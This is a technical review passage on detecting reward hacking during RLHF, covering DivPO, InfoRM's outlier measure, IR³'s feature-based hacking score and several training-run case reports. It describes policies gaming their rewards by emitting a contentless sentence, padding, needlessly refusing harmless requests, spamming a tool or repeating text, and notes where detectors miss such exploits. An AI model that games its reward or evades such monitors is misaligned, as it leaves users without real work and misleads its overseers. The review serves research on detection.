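Lanchantin and colleagues also changed diversity deliberately to see whether quality changed with it, using Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Standard DPO would train on the best and the worst. DivPO instead chooses the most unusual answer from a group near the top of the reward range and rejects the most ordinary one from a group near the bottom. A setting $\rho$ determines how wide these two groups are, and at $\rho=0$ the method is the same as DPO.

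In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model suggested five words for a story with a given title. At $\rho=30\%$, DivPO produced 74.6% more diverse words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO answers contained 58 different words and had the same average proxy reward, so at least for this title, DPO's narrower word choice did not increase the reward.

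The original model then wrote full stories using the keywords as prompts. As $\rho$ increased from 1% to 50%, the number of different words rose from 709 to 921 and the reward fell from 0.164 to 0.153. It isn't clear that the stories became worse, because the reward model ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and graded the stories. The decline might reflect a loss of quality or of whatever ArmoRM overrates.

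Another task allowed a more independent check. The model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The training reward was 1 if the format was valid and 0 otherwise, and ArmoRM took no part in training. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs. In the versions of the methods that generate new training pairs throughout the run, the results were as follows:

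| Model | Diversity, averaged over the three attributes | Valid format | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, favouring rare words | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |
| DivPO, favouring improbable outputs | 46.3% | 98.3% | 0.134 |

DPO reduced diversity by almost two thirds, while the version of DivPO that favoured rare words more than doubled it. Both had almost the same training reward and ArmoRM score. DPO therefore narrowed the outputs severely without a measurable loss of quality, although short descriptions of invented people may give ArmoRM little to distinguish. GPT-4o, with a diversity of only 1.2%, scored 0.140. The reward checked only the format, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit it. The result supports the view that narrowing can be a false alarm for exploitation, but it can't show whether preserving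 variety would help when a policy is exploiting a flawed reward model.

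## Detectors that read internal states

Counting phrases catches only the phrases someone thought to count, and a general diversity measure can miss an exploit that affects a small share of outputs. Some researchers therefore look for exploitation in hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### Why an exploit must leave a trace

A typical reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector $h$, and its last layer computes the score from that vector:

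$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

Two answers with the same vector get the same score, so a policy can't raise its reward without changing $h$. This holds even if nobody has identified the exploit and the text statistics barely change. In the earlier example where 1% of outputs were overrated by 1,000 points, the KL divergence was tiny, but the vectors of those outputs would have to lie very far along $w$.

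Real improvements also move $h$ along $w$, because that is how any answer earns a higher score. A detector therefore needs another way to tell improvements from exploits. InfoRM treats an output as suspect if it falls outside the range of the reference model's outputs, while IR³ learns from examples of known exploits. The experiments on both methods mostly involve exploits that a reader can see in the text, such as padding and needless refusals. They do not establish that hidden states reveal exploits that a good text measure would miss.

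### A reward model with a bottleneck

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes InfoRM, a reward model that squeezes each answer through a narrow, noisy channel before scoring it. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra layer, computes a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each of 128 or 256 latent numbers. The model then draws each latent number at random, $z_j=m_j+s_j\,\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. A small decoder network turns the vector $z$ into a reward. Training maximises the average of

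$$\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}-\eta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,y_r\}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The right-hand term charges the model for every piece of information it keeps about an answer, and $\eta$ sets the price. For a single latent number the charge is

$$\tfrac12\left(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\log s_j^2\right)$$

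A latent number that ignores the answer is pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and incurs no penalty. One that signals a trait clearly, with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats per answer. At $\eta=0.1$, the setting that worked best, this lowers the objective by 0.46 for each pair of answers. A model that guesses at random which answer the annotator chose loses 0.69 on the left-hand term, so encoding a trait raises the objective only if it improves prediction a good deal.

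The bottleneck filters out traits that don't help predict the annotators' choices. The researchers argue that it filters out traits irrelevant to human preferences, but an irrelevant trait can still help predict those choices. The apologies in the invented example of the crashing program did, so a bottleneck would probably keep them.

InfoRM's measured benefits are modest. It predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model on test data like the training data. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, it was more accurate with all four language models tested, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Policies trained on it also wrote considerably shorter answers, so the bottleneck seems to weaken some accidental associations, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

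### Counting outliers

To look for exploits, the researchers run the reference model's outputs through InfoRM and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their latent vectors. They then measure how far each of the trained policy's outputs lies from that cloud, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose the reference outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same for both shifts. In a comparison on one model and dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked outputs from normal ones.

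The 2024 conference version of this work used a cruder measure, the Cluster Separation Index. It grouped the trained policy's outputs into clusters in the latent space, took the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference output, and added up these distances, weighted by cluster size. The total had no natural threshold. The October 2025 version introduced the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which has one. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each output $i$ then gets a p-value, $p_i$, which is the probability that a reference output would lie at least as far out, and

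$$\text{MOP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[p_i<0.01]$$

A policy that hasn't changed should have a MOP of about 1%, but the baseline may differ because the researchers first discard reference outputs far from the centre to make the rest look more normal. This shrinks $\Sigma$, which makes every distance larger. Anyone using the measure would benefit from first computing it on a fresh set of reference outputs.

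MOP can't show whether a policy has mode-collapsed, because it measures how far outputs are displaced from the reference model's, not how concentrated they are. A policy that collapses onto one output with an exactly average latent vector has a MOP of zero, while a policy whose outputs scatter far out in every direction has a MOP of 100%, even though it is more varied than the reference model.

MOP can also miss widespread hoarding. With 128 latent numbers, the squared distance of a reference output averages 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. Suppose every output of a trained policy now contains some favoured trait, which moves it three standard deviations in a single direction. This adds only 9 to the average squared distance and raises MOP from 1% to about 4%. The change is hard to see because MOP tests outputs one at a time. Comparing averages would make it obvious, since a shift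 of three standard deviations in the mean of 100 outputs is 30 standard errors.

### Are the outliers exploits?

The main experiments used PPO to train four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the policy optimised a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later in training. In GPT-4's comparisons with the reference model's answers, the policy's answers also became markedly worse in the later stages. The researchers had no gold reward, so the evidence that quality fell comes only from GPT-4.

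The researchers also used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers, asking it to check each answer, given its prompt, for severe repetition, excessive caution, and straying from the question. Answers with these faults had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other answers, and this held on 15 datasets with all four models.

GPT-4 labeled the answers without access to the reward, so its label means only that an answer had one of three familiar faults. A repetitive answer would get the label even if the reward model had scored it poorly. Because severe repetition counts as hacking by definition, this comparison also can't test whether the two are linked. An exploit with none of the three faults, such as a confidently invented fact, would count as a normal answer.

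Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers penalised the distance during training by subtracting $\gamma D_M(z)$ from the reward, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking on helpfulness prompts, but some remained on harmlessness prompts. If large distances mark exploits, the penalty should help mainly on the harmlessness prompts, and it did. GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy to the unpenalised one by 15 to 26 percentage points on harmlessness prompts, depending on the model, and by 3 to 12 points on helpfulness prompts.

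The distance penalty also did better than a KL penalty, by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness prompts and 4 to 6 on harmlessness prompts. Unlike a KL penalty, it lets the policy change freely as long as its outputs stay within the familiar range of the latent space.

A short derivation explains why the distance should matter. Suppose the reward is linear in the latent vector, $r=\theta\cdot z$, and for simplicity that $\mu=0$. The comparison data determine $\theta$ well in directions where answers vary a lot and badly where they hardly vary. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate, and let the plausible values be those with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)\le B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any plausible $\theta$ gives to an output is

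$$\min_{\theta}\;\theta\cdot z=\hat\theta\cdot z-\sqrt{B}\,D_M(z)$$

Subtracting a multiple of the distance is therefore the same as optimising the worst plausible reward. The derivation assumes that chosen and rejected answers are independent, which is doubtful because both respond to the same prompt. It also shows only that an outlier's reward is uncertain. The reward could be too low as easily as too high, although an optimiser will mostly find outliers whose reward is too high.

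Distance depends on how unusual an output is, so it could in principle detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares, such as the formulaic answers that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

### Using the outlier count during training

MOP sets its threshold from the reference model's outputs, so it does not need examples of a known exploit, but it does need a suitable latent space. In the hidden states of a standard reward model, the researchers found that outliers were scattered and did not reliably indicate hacked answers. They conclude that MOP works only with InfoRM. A developer who optimises against a standard reward model could still train a separate InfoRM model to monitor the run, as the researchers did for their standard runs.

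The distance penalty directly discouraged large distances during training, so the low MOP of policies trained with it is not independent evidence that they exploit less. The same problem affected ensembles whose disagreement was part of the reward.

The researchers also used MOP to choose $\eta$, which sets how strongly the bottleneck compresses information. MOP rose late in training when $\eta$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above. They chose 0.1, the lowest value that removed the outliers, assuming that less compression is better. GPT-4's judgements also favoured 0.1. MOP alone was not enough to choose the value, because it does not show when a higher $\eta$ may discard useful information.

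Stopping training when MOP rose produced a better policy than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. This is a useful result, but a diagnostic has to beat the simple rule of stopping every run after the same number of steps, and that rule might have done equally well.

### Splitting a reward into features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a trained policy and its reference model, without access to the reward model. They first reconstruct a reward that would explain how the two differ. For each prompt, a network sees one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference model, and learns scores $R(x,y)$ that identify the trained policy's answer:

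$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained policy})=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best possible scores are $R(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, up to a constant for each prompt. This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward. The network has about 98 million parameters and trains on 50,000 contrasts.

The reconstruction describes what training changed, which may differ from what the reward model rewarded. In the earlier example of a question with two equally rewarded answers, gradient ascent raised the odds of one over the other from 1.5 to nearly 13. The reconstructed reward would score the more likely answer about 2 points higher, although the real reward was the same for both. Mode collapse caused by the update rule would therefore look as if the reward model had scored one answer higher.

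In tests with five known reward models, the distortion was limited, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 between the reconstructed and real rewards. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in every test, which its results contradict. Policies trained from scratch on the reconstructed reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, as judged by GPT-4.

The next step breaks the reconstructed reward into parts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Beigi and colleagues train one on the vectors just before the reward network's last layer. Because that layer is linear, the reward becomes a sum, apart from a small reconstruction error:

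$$R(x,y)\approx c+\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the output, zero for most features, and $\omega_i$ is the reward per unit of strength.

To find the features behind an exploit, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked outputs. For each feature, let $\bar H_i$ be its average contribution, $\omega_i f_i$, on these examples, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary data. The hacking index is

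$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A feature counts as suspect if $H_i$ exceeds 2 and $\bar H_i$ is positive. Suppose a feature for clear explanation contributes 3.0 points on hacked outputs and 2.8 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its index is 0.4. A feature for padding contributes 0.9 points on hacked outputs, but its usual contribution is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its index is 4. The method flags only the padding feature. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because $\sigma_i$ measures the spread of single outputs and $\bar H_i$ is an average. With 100 examples, an index of 2 corresponds to a difference of 20 standard errors.

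In one setting, policies padded their answers, and the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the passages that most activated each feature, and the summaries fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In another setting, policies refused harmless requests, and the method flagged 19 features, which covered refusal formulas, hedging and phrases about safety. Hoarding consists of features like these, and the method found them without a list of phrases to look for, which removes one weakness of counting.

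### How well the hacking score works

The suspect features' total contribution to an output's reward serves as its hacking score. Beigi and colleagues tested how well this score separates hacked from other outputs and compared it with the proxy reward and with a simple heuristic for each setting. The results are AUROC values, the same measure as the AUC in Abahana's experiment, so 0.5 is guessing:

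| Setting | Proxy reward | Heuristic | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padded answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper defines hacked outputs as those with a high proxy reward and misaligned behaviour, but does not explain how outputs were labelled as hacked. The calibration examples and the test both depend on those labels. If the same judge applied the same criteria to both, the score may reflect that judge's habits.

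The abstract and introduction also claim precision above 90%, once for identifying features and once for detecting outputs. Neither figure appears in the results. For outputs, precision depends on what share of hacked cases the detector is allowed to miss, and the claim does not specify that share. The reported area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds, is between 0.78 and 0.84.

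As with InfoRM, the most convincing test is an intervention. In the setting with a synthetic gold reward, ordinary PPO reached a gold reward of 3.52, and the proxy reward was 1.86 higher. After further training with a penalty on the suspect features, the gold reward was 4.38 and the gap between the two rewards was 0.41. If the suspect features had mostly represented real quality, penalising them should have lowered the gold reward. For comparison, a length penalty reached a gold reward of 3.85 and InfoRM reached 3.95. In the refusal setting, the same penalty on suspect features lowered refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

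The method requires that somebody has already noticed the exploit and collected examples of it, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. They also report little overlap between the suspect features for padding and those for refusals, so a score calibrated on padding would probably miss a policy that had started to refuse too much. Because the method works on finished policies, it can explain an exploit after training but has not yet been used to warn of one during training.

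### Similarity in the policy's own hidden states

InfoRM and IR³ both read the hidden states of a reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, examined whether the policy's hidden states carry information about preferences. They compared pairs of answers with known preference labels. On average, two answers with the same label, both preferred or both rejected, had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Answers with more similar hidden states also tended to receive closer scores from the reward model.

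A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time will have similar hidden states and similar scores, whether the answer is good or bad, so these findings do not make similarity a sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues observed that responses to a prompt became more homogeneous later in training and that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. Similarity is therefore another measure of concentration, with the same risk of false alarms as embedding similarity.

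R2M uses the policy's hidden states to improve the reward model, not to detect exploits. It feeds the policy's last-layer states into the part of the reward model that computes the score, and retrains that part throughout the run. Each training pair consists of the policy's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, with the reward model's ranking as the label. The retraining uses no new human judgements, so if the reward model wrongly ranks an apology above an explanation, the update will reinforce that mistake.

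Even so, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, R2M raised the win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%, so the states do contain useful information. The better policy wrote answers that were about 8% shorter. It also had a larger KL divergence from the reference model, so an alarm based on KL divergence alone would have flagged it and not the weaker one.

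### Comparison with counting

None of these experiments compares a detector based on hidden states with repetition-n, distinct-n or the share of outputs that contain a given phrase. The closest comparison is in IR³, which used length as its heuristic for padded answers. Length reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.88 for the hacking score, so the hidden states improved detection, but a count of caveats and restatements might have narrowed the gap. IR³ doesn't name the heuristics for its other two settings. If the one for refusals was a search for refusal phrases, its AUROC of 0.63 would be evidence in favour of hidden states.

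Repetition-n would be an unusually strong baseline for InfoRM, because severe repetition was one of the three grounds for calling an answer hacked. On answers with that fault, a count of repeated n-grams might match the Mahalanobis distance with very little computation. Needless refusals would probably need a second count, of phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A latent space seems most likely to have an advantage on answers that stray from the question, since they need not share any wording. GPT-4's instructions already distinguished the three faults, but it returned only a single yes or no for each answer. Asking it to name the fault would let researchers measure which kind of detector does better on each.

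## Case reports from training runs

Some evidence about exploitation comes from single training runs in which a policy earned a high reward for something its developers did not want. In some runs the policy collapsed onto one output or action, and in others it hoarded a feature. The evidence that quality fell is much stronger in some reports than in others.

### Two process rewards with opposite results

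A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model gives the whole solution one score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested two process reward models, each as the policy's only reward. They also checked the policy's final answers, so accuracy can serve as the gold reward.

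One of the reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, specialises in finding the first error in a solution. The reward for each solution was the lowest score the model gave to any of its steps. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0%. By then, the policy gave the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Because the reward is the minimum of the step scores, a single sentence that contains no mathematics is a very good way to maximise it. Each further step can lower the reward but never raise it, so a complete and correct solution can at best tie with that sentence. If every step had an independent 95% chance of a high score, a ten-step solution would avoid a low score only 60% of the time.

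Tiwari and colleagues had also edited ordinary solutions, or the questions they answered, and recorded how the reward changed on average. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter versions of the two reward models suggest why the policies went different ways:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
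| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen model penalised errors heavily, but its scores hardly changed when the question was removed. A sentence that fits any question and makes no claims therefore incurred little penalty.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, the other reward model, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its estimate at the last step was the reward. A policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised its reward from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed, and they do not report a collapse like the Qwen policy's. A policy can increase this reward by continuing to write, as long as what it adds looks like progress.

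To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The style component is therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

of the gain. This estimate could be somewhat off in either direction. Rephrasing lowered the score of ordinary solutions by 0.02 with the larger Skywork model, and if the same applies here, the share attributable to style is 38%. On the other hand, a rephrased solution may keep some of the style that the reward model likes, such as a long series of confident steps, in which case 43% is too low. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that does not make it an improvement in reasoning. A new wrong argument would survive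 rephrasing too.

Neither of the tests that used less compute predicted the exploits that emerged in training, which is worrying. Rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions but removed much of the Skywork policy's gain. The researchers also searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the smaller Skywork model, this raised the average from 0.237 to 0.954, mostly through formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which looks like an extreme form of hoarding. The same search failed against the Qwen model, but reinforcement learning exploited that model within 100 steps by leaving the solution out, which the search could not do because it could only add text.

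The two exploited rewards produced opposite signatures. Comparing answers to different problems would have caught the Qwen policy at once, but checking for repetition within each answer would have missed it, because the sentence contains no repeated bigram. An alarm for shrinking answers would also have caught it, but would miss a policy that writes elaborate solutions. Tiwari and colleagues report no measure of diversity, so the Skywork policy may also have narrowed, in a less obvious way. That run is good evidence of exploitation, but it is poor evidence that quality declined, because accuracy was near zero from the start.

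### A slide-making agent that made no slides

The agent in *Learning to Present* had 14 tools for researching, writing and editing a slide presentation. Each action earned the resulting change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the action succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. The tool for reviewing the slides always counted as successful, even when there were no slides. This flaw was in a hand-written rule, not a learned model.

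After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its 48 test assignments, with an average quality of 0.724. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool on all 35 turns, produced no slides and scored 0 for quality. Its reward for the episode was 0.35, the sum of 35 bonuses of 0.01.

That is less than the reward for doing the job. The changes in quality add up to the final quality, so an episode that ends with a presentation of quality 0.724 earns 0.724 before bonuses and penalties. The agent had settled on a safe behavior that was not the highest-scoring one available. This happened partly because training compared only two attempts at a time and rescaled their rewards to +1 and −1. A gap of 0.03 between a pointless review and a useful action that failed therefore counted as much as a large difference in quality. The run also had no KL penalty. The loophole determined which tool the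 agent collapsed onto, but the reward alone doesn't explain why it collapsed.

This run also contains a useful warning about measures of variety. The researchers initially took the wide spread of rewards around step 300 as a sign of healthy diversity. Setting the spread beside the checkpoint scores shows how late it responded:

| Training steps | Average reward | Highest minus lowest reward | Slide quality at the end |
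|---|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.81 | 0.724 |
| 200–249 | −0.59 | 0.69 | not reported |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 300–349 | −0.24 | 0.69 | not reported |
| 350–399 | −0.13 | 0.38 | not reported |

Quality had fallen to zero by step 300, but the spread stayed at 0.69 until about step 350. The paper attributes the remaining spread to leftover behaviour from the original model. Counting tool calls would have been far more informative, since the agent at step 300 took two useful actions and then called the review tool 33 times. But without results between steps 200 and 300, we can't tell whether that count rose before quality fell or at the same time.

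### Critiques, search queries and emotion words

A favoured feature can accumulate because the reward measures coverage and penalises excess too little. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model had to criticise two answers and choose the better one. It exploited two successive measures of how well its critiques matched human ones. The first was recall, the share of the human criticisms that appeared in the model's critique. The model responded by listing far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse even as its training reward rose.

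The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Excess criticisms now lower the score, yet the model began to repeat itself late in a long run under F1. The paper does not explain why repetition raised the score, but the scoring model may have counted every copy. Suppose the annotators made two criticisms, and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes the matching criticism nine times, precision rises to 9/12 and F1 to 0.60, above the paper's threshold of 0.5. The evidence of harm is fairly good because the model's verdicts also got worse. The researchers changed the scoring instructions so that the scoring model checks for repeated arguments first.

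In a healthier run described later in the same paper, more varied critiques went with better quality. A model trained with the critique reward used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while one trained only on choosing the right answer used 1,633. The second model relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". It was also less accurate, averaging 61.6% over seven benchmarks against 63.4% (the paper gives 64.8% for the better model, which doesn't match its individual scores). Some of the vocabulary difference may be due to length, since longer critiques contain more different words.

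The evidence of harm is weaker for the query rewriter that Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, built for TikTok's video search. When someone searches soon after watching a video, the rewriter uses that video to make the query more specific. A relevance model, which TikTok also uses to rank search results, scores the new query against videos that users clicked, videos they ignored and random ones. If the average scores are $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$, the reward before later corrections is

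$$r=\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is small. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them ran into the length limit, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues concluded that the rewriter was hedging, adding keywords so that the query would be relevant to more of the clicked videos. The reward also took no account of whether the limit had cut a rewrite off.

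They added a small penalty for length and another for reaching the limit, then trained two versions on the same week of data:

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Entropy over the ten likeliest tokens | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The last row fits poorly with the diagnosis. If hedging inflated $S_{\text{pos}}$, discouraging it should have lowered $S_{\text{pos}}$, but the shorter rewrites scored higher. Perhaps the unpenalised rewriter had drifted so far that its extra keywords no longer raised even the proxy score. Both values come from the relevance model that supplied the reward, so they are not independent evidence about quality. Tests with real users showed that the rewriter improved search, but they did not compare hedged rewrites with concise ones.

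*AffectGPT-RL* reports no measured loss of accuracy from its emotion recogniser's long lists of near-synonyms. The researchers tried three penalties on these lists. If a recording has three correct labels and the model names nine emotions, the penalties multiply the reward by 1/7, 1/3 or 1/2. All three stopped the overlong lists. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the three penalties, from strictest to mildest. The benchmark ignores synonyms just as the reward did, so it was unlikely to show that the long lists were worse. The paper identifies the harm as slower output that is harder to read. Whether this counts as a fall in the gold reward depends on whether the gold reward includes readability.

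### Repetition that a teacher model scored highly

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher. The student writes the answers, and the teacher only scores them, token by token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat the teacher as an implicit reward model. Each token the student writes has an advantage of

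$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Training favours tokens with a higher advantage.

The researchers compared a pair of models for which this method works with a pair for which other researchers had already reported a collapse. They tested both students on competition mathematics before and after training:

| | Working pair, before | Working pair, after | Collapsing pair, before | Collapsing pair, after |
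|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 37.1% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 11,190 | 9,720 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 12.5% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severe repetition | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The teacher in the collapsing pair showed no severe repetition in its own answers, but it gave high scores to repetition in the student's answers, and the formula suggests why. At any point in a text, the average advantage of the tokens the student might choose next is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$, which is never positive and is zero only when the two models agree. Text on which they disagree therefore tends to score below zero. Once a phrase has occurred a hundred times in a row, both models will probably predict it again, so further repetition would tend to score close to zero.

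Suppose the student gives each token in an ordinary 150-token answer a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.4, so the average advantage is −0.41. Another answer starts with 150 such tokens, then repeats a phrase for 8,000 more, each with a probability of 0.99 under the student and 0.98 under the teacher. Its average advantage is −0.02. A repetitive answer can therefore rank near the top even when the teacher gives its opening tokens a much lower probability than the student does.

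The collapsing student's accuracy rose along with its repetition, so compared only with its starting point, it belongs in the upper right cell of the table. But the repetition held its accuracy back. When Cui and colleagues excluded truncated or failed answers from the training loss, the student recovered from the collapse and averaged 13.2% accuracy on four test sets instead of 10.2%. The gain was 2.6 points with a larger teacher and only 0.5 with another teacher. These comparisons are stronger evidence than before-and-after scores because each kept the teacher and training data the same.

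General diversity was less informative. The researchers took 16 answers to each problem, measured the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, and averaged the ten smallest distances. This average fell slightly in the successful run and sharply in the one that collapsed. An alarm triggered by any decline would have flagged the successful run, even though the student's accuracy was rising by 16 points. A threshold between the two declines would have separated the runs, but with only one of each kind, we can't know whether it would work elsewhere. The training loss converged smoothly in both runs, so it gave no warning of the collapse.

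### Checking the top-scoring outputs before training

The preference for repetition was visible before training. Cui and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained students, ranked them by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. For the working pair, answers in higher-ranked groups were shorter and more often correct. For the collapsing pair, hardly any answers were correct in any group, while length and severe repetition increased towards the top. One answer in the top group was almost entirely "T 10", repeated 2,043 times.

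The overall rate of severe repetition, 4.2%, would not have looked alarming. But if all those answers were in the top-scoring tenth, they would make up 42% of it, and optimisation shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs. Even best-of-10 selection picks an output from the top tenth of the reference distribution 65% of the time. An average over all outputs hides how a trait is distributed across scores, which is what matters.

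The same check should work with an ordinary reward model. It involves sampling about a thousand outputs from the reference model, scoring them with the proxy, sorting them into tenths by score, and comparing the tenths on length, repetition and any other suspicious trait. A trait that is much more common among the highest-scoring outputs will probably spread during training. It isn't necessarily a fault, since correctness was also more common among the highest-scoring outputs for the working pair. The check still requires gold scores for a sample from each tenth, but that means a few hundred judgements before training instead of new ones at every checkpoint.

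The check will miss rare exploits. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, but the policy may still find it during a long training run. The policy that learned to write a single empty sentence might have passed the check if, before training, it always followed such a sentence with an attempt at the problem. When Cui and colleagues ranked the answers, they already knew which pair would collapse. They found a similar pattern with two larger teachers, but nobody has yet used the ranking to predict runs whose outcomes were unknown.

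### Why published cases give no error rates

Before these cases, *SuperHF* (Mukobi et al., 2023), a paper on a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, had already called collapse a clear symptom of reward hacking. It measured collapse by the average METEOR similarity between outputs, which was lower with a KL penalty. That result is compatible with the paper's view but can't confirm it, because a KL penalty tends to preserve variety even when the reward contains no errors.

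Counting published cases would not show how reliably hoarding and mode collapse indicate exploitation either, because researchers tend to publish striking failures. An agent that calls one tool 35 times is more likely to be written up than a policy whose varied answers have become slightly less accurate. Suppose 100 runs exploit their reward and only 40 of them show obvious concentration on a few actions or outputs. If half of those 40 are published, but only one in twenty of the other 60, readers will see 20 reports with concentration and 3 without. Concentration will appear to accompany exploitation 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. False alarms are even harder to count, because few people write papers about healthy runs that happened to narrow.

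The cases also vary more than their labels suggest. An independent score clearly fell for the Qwen policy, the slide-making agent and the critique writer. Accuracy stayed near zero for the Skywork policy and rose for the collapsing student. The reports on the query rewriter and the emotion recogniser include no independent score that could have shown a decline.

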